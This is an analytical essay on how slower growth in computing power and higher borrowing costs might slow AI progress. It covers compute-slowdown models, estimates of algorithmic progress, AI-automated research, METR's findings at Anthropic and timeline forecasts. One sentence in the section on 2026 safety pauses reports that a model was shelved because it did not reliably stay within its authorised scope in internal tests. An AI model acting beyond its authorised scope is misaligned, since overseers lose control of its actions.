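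World output sets a looser limit. The table starts with AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes world output of $120 trillion, growing 5% a year in dollars.

| Growth in AI spending | Reaches 2% of world output | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 1.7x a year | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 1.4x a year | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to roads. If spending on AI reached 5% of output, it would make up a fifth of that investment. That could happen only if other investment shrank or AI made the economy grow much faster.

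OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing faster than the industry as a whole for only a few more years. Epoch AI gives an example in which they start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

### Railways and telecoms

Earlier investment booms show that spending can go well beyond today's level. British railway companies spent about 7% of national income on construction in 1847. AI capital spending in 2026 is equivalent to about 3% of US output, although some of it takes place in other countries. But four years after the railway boom's peak, construction spending had fallen by more than two-thirds.

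US railway companies laid about 7,400 miles of new track in 1871. After a financial panic in 1873, construction fell to about 1,700 miles in 1875. It passed its old peak around 1881 and exceeded 11,500 miles in 1882. Investors lost a lot of money, but the railway network kept growing throughout.

The telecoms boom ended in a similar way. US telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it when those customers failed. Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders carries a similar risk. Internet traffic kept growing after the crash, partly because the new owners of the cables could offer capacity cheaply.

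Much of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom sat unused for years, while in 2026 even six-year-old AI chips found customers. But the cables and railway lines lasted for decades, whereas AI chips lose value within a few years, so a long fall in investment would leave the next generation of developers with much less equipment they could use.

On the other hand, computing gets much cheaper each year, which railway track didn't. Suppose AI spending followed American railway construction after 1871 and fell by 77% in four years. If chips kept improving 1.4x a year, companies at the bottom of the slump would still buy almost 90% as much new computing a year as at the peak. If the slump slowed chip progress to 1.2x a year, they would buy about half as much.

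## If computing power grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

How much AI progress slows depends mainly on where better algorithms come from. If researchers need ever more computing power to find them, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of what AI can do. If good ideas come mostly from people, or from AI systems working as researchers, progress could slow much less.

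### From computing to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens if better algorithms depend on computing power. It starts from two trends between 2019 and 2025. Time horizons on software tasks, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, doubled about every seven months, and R&D compute grew at a roughly constant percentage rate.

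Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

Yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing that researchers use to try out ideas. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The main result follows in four steps:

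1. Suppose that 1% more effective compute raises the horizon by γ%. The horizon's growth rate is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C.
2. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
3. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. With computing growing as quickly as it has, A gets close to this rate within months.
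4. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at rate γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. Because the horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving 4x a year gives 2x a year, and a fourfold increase then takes two years instead of one. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from an earlier study of OpenAI. With these values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as computing. If computing grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles every seven months, in line with the record up to 2025.

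### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so compute varies while algorithmic efficiency stays fixed. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

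They had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. Most of the horizons are estimates from scores on other tests. For Llama they also used METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. The correction raised R² to 0.949, but the trend still levelled off somewhat.

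The fit is good across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and it suggests that doubling the horizon with fixed algorithms takes about 4.6 times as much compute. But two families are a small sample, and the test covers only the first equation, not the model's more controversial claim that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

### How far the forecasts slip

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They projected that OpenAI's R&D compute would grow at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly.

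If computing power grew more slowly, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies, and 50% reliability on week-long tasks only about two years later.

Later milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon's growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, in 2030, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late, in 2036. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches the one-month milestone later and is delayed more.

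The delays would be longer if the levelling off among the largest models is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, but in the model, a bigger budget changes the growth rate only while the budget keeps growing. On the $600 billion path from the previous section, the slowdown would start about two years earlier than in the forecast, though from a higher level. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028, which implies faster growth. If research takes half of its $50 billion computing budget in 2026, R&D compute would grow about 3x a year until 2028, much closer to the old trend.

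### Do better algorithms need more computing?

In the second equation, only experiments improve algorithms, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI improves itself on a fixed amount of computing power.

Companies use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Experiments may also have to grow along with the models, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If each experiment needs four times as much computing as last year's, a company that quadruples its computing for experiments can run no more of them than before.

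Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. OpenAI's staff was growing about 1.6x a year. If that continued while the growth rate of computing power halved, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If the company also slowed its hiring, the fall would again be close to 50%. But this version doesn't cover AI researchers, whose number and ability could grow much faster than those of a human workforce.

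How much AI progress slows depends largely on whether research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, labour and computing are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one, either can largely replace the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports two estimates from the same earlier study. The elasticity is 2.58 if all research compute counts as the input, but about zero if the input is experiments at the scale of the largest models. AI researchers could make up for scarce computing if the first estimate is right, but would mostly have to wait for experiments to finish if the second is.

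The table gives the horizon's doubling time when γ is 0.45. In both columns, algorithms start out improving 3.7x a year, the rate the model implies when computing grows 4x.

| Growth in computing | Algorithms slow down with computing | Algorithms keep improving 3.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2x a year | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1.4x a year | 28 months | 11 months |

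If budgets stop growing and only chips improve, the doubling time quadruples in one case and rises by about 60% in the other.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress concern the computing needed to train a model, but *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers the cost of running one. The intervals in the table are 95%, except the one for running cost, which is 90%.

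| What was measured | Gain per year | Interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x | Tadepalli |
| Computing to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5x | 1.4–8x | Tadepalli |
| Language-model training, small models | 1.5x | | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language-model training, largest models | 2.5x | | Cunningham and colleagues |
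| Growth in time horizons that training compute doesn't explain | 3.5x | 2–37x | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Computing cost of running a model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 3.2x | 1.5–6.8x | Gundlach and colleagues |
| All stages of language-model training together | 10x | | Cunningham and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates lie between 2.5x and 3.5x, which is reassuring given how different the methods are, but the intervals are wide. The estimate based on time horizons is especially uncertain because it is calculated by dividing the horizon's growth rate by γ and then subtracting the growth rate of compute, so an error in any of these three numbers affects it.

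The dependence of these gains on scale matters most in a slowdown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach also led, accounted for a total efficiency gain of about 6,930x between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, 2,700x of this came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Dividing the total by 2,700 leaves only about 2.6x, or 9% a year, for all other changes.

The 9% figure is too pessimistic as a forecast of progress without growth in computing power, because researchers may find methods that work better at today's scale.

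Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the dependence on scale with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute times either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing until training compute also increases. If real algorithms work even partly like this, then during a computing slowdown AI researchers could make many discoveries that developers couldn't use until they had more compute.

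### Why AI gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. To focus on models that a cost-conscious customer would choose, they left out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3x a year, or 4.6x for open models alone. Anyone can offer to run an open model, so competition keeps profit margins low and the price is a better guide to the real cost. Gundlach and colleagues divided the 4.6x by 1.43x for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2x for better algorithms. That is about 70% of the 5.3x fall on a logarithmic scale. On AIME, a test of competition mathematics, the price fell 11.7x a year,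 and better algorithms accounted for 3.3x, or about half on the same scale.

The hardware adjustment is slightly too large because it treats a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, when the actual fall is only 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithmic part to about 3.5x. The choice of models matters more. When all open models are included, not only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, less than the hardware adjustment alone.

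Existing abilities became cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year, because the best models became larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. At a constant price, scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast. The slowdown would have been much smaller on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering problems.

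This is a second way scarce computing could slow the best models. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts leave it out because they cover only R&D compute. It affects most users less, since they don't need the best model for every task. If algorithms only halved the cost of a given ability each year, a task too expensive to automate in 2026 would cost 94% less by 2030.

### Can AI research sustain itself?

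AI systems that do research are the most likely way for progress to separate from computing. Cunningham and colleagues get their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per ECI point, by multiplying three quantities, whose product has to exceed one:

Return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

They put the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3x a year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the ECI. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

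Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per ECI point, on a survey of Anthropic's engineers. In the survey, done for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, the engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. The ECI rose by 16 points between the models of that time and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

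A loop below the threshold still makes research more productive. On these numbers, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 ECI points. The better AI then raises research effort by another 0.6%, which leads to a smaller improvement in the next round. Together, the rounds make algorithms about 2.4% more efficient, so AI assistance more than doubles the effect of outside inputs. But if computing and staff both grow half as fast, algorithmic progress in this model eventually slows by half too.

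The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If they actually improve 10x a year and research inputs still grow 3x, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. If they improve 2.5x a year, the threshold is about 18%.

Tadepalli splits the threshold into two conditions. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and it has to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that human researchers still have to do limit the pace of research. A company whose AI learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and it gains no additional automated researchers.

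Each condition requires a return above one. For efficiency, doubling all the research done so far must cut the cost of running AI by more than half. Tadepalli estimates this return at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return for new tasks at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). He drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

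The second estimate depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The 60% figure comes from METR's collection of tasks with measured human completion times, which includes only 15 tasks longer than four hours and none longer than 18.5 hours. Real research projects often take months, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the tasks in the collection.

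A bigger limitation is that Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the largest potential bottlenecks. Using his figure for the growth of research inputs including experiments lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, and the central estimate no longer produces an explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour never limits progress, while Tadepalli assumes that experiments never do. The truth is probably in between, and for a developer short of computing power it is likely to be closer to Whitfill and colleagues' assumption.

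Whitfill is also one of the economists who calculated the 15% threshold. In informal notes that METR (2026) published, he and Cunningham call that calculation "very loose". They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some methods are already close to their limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. If training has two steps that each use half the computing, an AI that eliminates the computing needed for one cuts the total only by half. AI may also improve mainly at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as optimising code, without getting much better at choosing research directions.

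Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that AI models will become central to their own development, but expects more waste and repetition as companies add agents and computing power. Progress would then look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, many of which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

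- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude and by its human researchers, Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

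Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. In September 2026 it said Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

These figures measure activity more than results. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a broader METR survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic itself has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

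Productivity can rise fourfold without doubling the pace of AI progress, because labour is only one input. Estimates of labour's share in AI research range from about one-third to two-thirds, with computing making up the rest. Quadrupling the labour would then multiply research effort by 1.6 to 2.5 (4^(1/3) to 4^(2/3)). Tadepalli estimates that algorithms supply 46% of the growth in time horizons and training compute supplies the rest. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same full factor as research effort, overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

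Some people expect much more acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the abilities of the AI systems doing the research.

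### Keeping the old pace with less computing

If growth in computing power slowed from 4x to 1.4x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 11x a year instead of 3.7x to keep the time horizon doubling every seven months. This calculation uses the values from Whitfill and colleagues.

A single jump in researchers' productivity can't keep that up, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. At a λ/β of 0.95, research effort would have to grow about 12x every year. A one-time increase of 1.6x to 2.5x, which a fourfold gain in labour productivity might produce, would cover only two to five months of that growth. Even if slower growth in computing still contributed 1.4x a year, AI researchers would have to supply the remaining growth of nearly 9x a year.

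The 100-fold increase at OpenAI shows how quickly AI labour can grow from a small base, but it can't happen again in the same way. A share that grew 100-fold in six months was at most 1% at the start, and it can't go above 100%. Once it reaches that limit, a company can run more AI researchers only by buying more chips or making its models use less computing power.

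## Do measurements of AI capability show a slowdown?

The main measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than before, and readings from the autumn of 2026 suggest a further acceleration. But these measures can't yet show the effect of borrowing costs in 2026, because most of the computers financed by that year's loans haven't started running.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, in a nearly straight line, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up slightly earlier, by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

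Epoch's data up to September 2026 show no clear change in the slope since then. Epoch sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the best model of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in about 15 months, or 19 a year. Part of the gain came in a jump that November, so it will take the next few models to tell whether the line has become steeper.

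If growth in computing slows, the index should rise more slowly. Suppose growth in computing fell from 4x to 1.4x a year and the index kept rising with the logarithm of effective compute. The index would then rise about 3.5 points a year instead of 14 if algorithmic progress slowed along with computing, and about 8.5 if it didn't. The milder slowdown would be hard to notice at first, because after a year the best score would be 5.5 points below the old trend, and Epoch's 90% intervals for single models are often 3 to 5 points wide.

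### Time horizons and cyber tasks

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons depends on where the trend starts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Globaia shows a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months, for a trend starting in 2023. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

By April 2026 the best model's horizon was roughly 17 hours, and the series had no newer measurement by mid-November. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Near that limit, a few lucky successes can look like an acceleration or hide a slowdown.

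The 80% horizon is easier to measure than the 50% horizon because it falls among shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 50% horizon is thus about eleven times the 80% horizon, whereas it would be about three times as long if tasks consisted of independent steps. *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion, notes that the two horizons used to rise together and relays a suggestion that measurement noise has inflated recent 50% values.

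Even so, the 80% horizon has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, estimates a doubling time of three to four months since 2024 and adds that growth may have slowed for the latest models. This is the closest thing to evidence of a slowdown in these measurements, but it was judged by eye from a handful of models. On the Institute's own cyber tasks, which test how well models can attack computer systems, the newest models of spring 2026 were above the earlier trend.

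### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The public series mainly cover models that companies have released. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

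Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

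Including other companies' models reduces the acceleration from 1.9x to 1.4x. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up. It may be too low if more of the rivals' older models' scores came from training aimed at these tests. An acceleration of 1.4x would mean about 21 points a year, close to the 19 points for the best public models since GPT-5.

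METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though this is little more than a guess. If that's right, the compute-based forecast of delays by Whitfill and colleagues omits an important factor, research labour. Whitfill and Cunningham are two of the four researchers who wrote METR's assessment. Computing for experiments may also have contributed to the speed-up, and Anthropic's total computing was growing quickly throughout, so the finding doesn't show that progress would stay fast if that growth stopped.

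Outsiders can't check most of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

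The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. METR saw no serious obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

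### Why scores flatten on a finished test

A score that stops rising near 100% says nothing about whether AI is still improving. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on how far its ability exceeds the question's difficulty:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The table shows a model whose ability rises by exactly two units a year.

| Year | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 6) |
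|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

Ability grew at the same pace throughout, even though progress seems to stop on the easy test and speed up sharply on the hard one. Scores on a real test may also flatten well below 100%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

Many tests have become too easy for AI in this way. The best score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 18% to 98.5%, which leaves future models almost no room to improve. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by rating every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The ECI instead estimates each test's difficulty from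 the scores of models that took several tests. Both methods still need tasks that the best models fail, and METR's collection is running out of them.

### Why a steady trend can't rule out a slowdown

An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential at first, then levels off towards a ceiling. The table compares a quantity that keeps doubling with one that starts growing at the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

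| Doubling periods | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

If measurements can be wrong by 20%, nobody could reliably distinguish the S-curve from the exponential until about the eighth doubling period. With a doubling time of four months, the S-curve would be at half the exponential's level only eight months after that. METR's steady trend therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown in the near future.

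It also doesn't make a slowdown likely, because an S-curve with a ceiling of one million would fit the first seven periods just as well. But making the ceiling a thousand times higher postpones the slowdown by only ten doublings, or a little over three years at four months each.

Progress can also consist of several S-curves, with a new method taking over as the old one runs out. In mid-2024 a forecaster might have extended the non-reasoning models' trend of 6 points a year, but reasoning models then brought a sudden gain and a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested various curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, fitted best overall, but for each measure several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate even for the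 past.

### When would the borrowing costs of 2026 show up?

Models released in 2026 ran largely on chips that companies had ordered and financed one to three years earlier. Suppose a developer borrowed to build a large data centre in October 2026, when Treasury yields were near their peak. Construction might take two years, and training and testing a model another six months, so the model would come out in spring 2029. If the developer instead cancelled the project because of the interest rate, its models would not start to fall behind until around that time.

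Some effects could come sooner. A company that buys chips for a building it already has waits only about six months for them, so smaller orders in late 2026 could hold back models starting in late 2027. A mild slowdown might then take another year to stand out in the ECI.

The models of 2024 to 2026 provide only weak evidence of how the previous rise in interest rates affected AI progress. Hyperscalers' capital spending dipped slightly in 2023, but the ECI began to rise faster the following year. High interest rates may do little to slow progress, or the arrival of reasoning models may have hidden their effect.

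The safety pauses of 2026 make capability measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

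At the recent pace, a one-month delay in releasing the best model would put the public frontier little more than one ECI point behind, which is too small to see. A six-month delay could put it 7 points behind. That gap would be larger than the one caused by a year of the milder computing slowdown, and it would have nothing to do with chips or interest rates.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters with access to much the same measurements give dates for AI milestones that differ by more than 20 years. Some of the gap arises because they define the milestones differently, but they also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development.

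Toby Ord wrote in early 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because of limits on computing and money. Companies had made fast gains by moving computing into reinforcement learning, which had started from a small base. He thought they could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that used for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. If it grew tenfold a year, the two increases would take two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as a company's total computing.

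The other method, letting models compute for longer on each question, raises the cost of every use. Ord noted that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and guessed that most would pay at most $10. If so, the computing used on each of their questions could rise about tenfold, and after that only as fast as computing gets cheaper. A commenter replied that people will pay far more for a model that can do longer and more valuable tasks. Anthropic's revenue supports this so far, at least for business customers.

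Ord had also expected a slight slowdown in 2026, which the ECI doesn't show. But he warned that benchmark scores might keep rising because companies were spending more on each attempt, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models has been rising. He also warned that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check, so high scores on such tasks are only partial evidence against his prediction.

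**The Forecasting Research Institute**, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

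Slower expected growth in computing may be one of several reasons for the median forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites another of the institute's surveys, in which the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. That is roughly 35 to 40 gigawatts, compared with perhaps 15 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and implies that power for AI will grow only about 1.2x a year. The experts have tended to be too cautious, however, and the institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

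The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI research by AI systems to matter most. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

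*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the method their group had relied on, which uses METR's time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding. The August update added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the group's forecast dates hardly changed.

METR's report on Anthropic greatly changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given this less than a 4% chance. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.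 That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland's own median had been around 2030.

The predictions in *AI 2027* have a mixed record. According to Second Thoughts, the group's own check found that AI was providing only 17% of the research speed-up the group had predicted by then, while AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it. METR's estimate, if correct, would put the speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario. But a forecast that moves by three years after one report on one company, with most of the report's evidence removed, could easily move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, even though he had expected an acceleration.

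If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time gain, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old pace. Globaia reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, where each gain speeds up the next, 2027 brings four to five years of such progress. A year of data isn't enough to tell whether the gain was one-time or is compounding.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios for 2030 that it considers plausible, and doesn't choose between them. Bengio and colleagues include the scenarios in their report.

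| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would lead there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Limits of current methods, scarce computing, a large fall in investment or no new breakthroughs | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Weak returns discourage investors; hardware, data and energy run short; reasoning generalises poorly | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
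| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks with general direction | Computing and data keep growing, and algorithms improve | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Breakthroughs and AI's growing contribution to research | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The second scenario is close to a long, gradual rise in capability. Money, computing and algorithms all contribute to that rise, so it wouldn't be possible to identify from a slowdown alone which of them was responsible.

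The scenarios have no probabilities and are less than a year old, so they have almost no track record. The report that contains them has already slightly underestimated the pace of progress. It assumed that 80% horizons, then about 30 minutes, would keep doubling every seven months and so take nearly two years to reach four hours. At the UK institute's more recent doubling time of 4.2 months, they would take about one year.

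Time horizons give a rough idea of what the third scenario requires. A working month is about 167 hours, about ten times the 17-hour horizon of April 2026, so reaching it would take about 3.3 doublings. The table starts from that date and uses the previous section's doubling times for the case where computing grows only 1.4x a year.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|
| 129 days, the trend since 2023 | Mid-2027 |
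| 7 months, the trend from 2019 to 2025 | Early 2028 |
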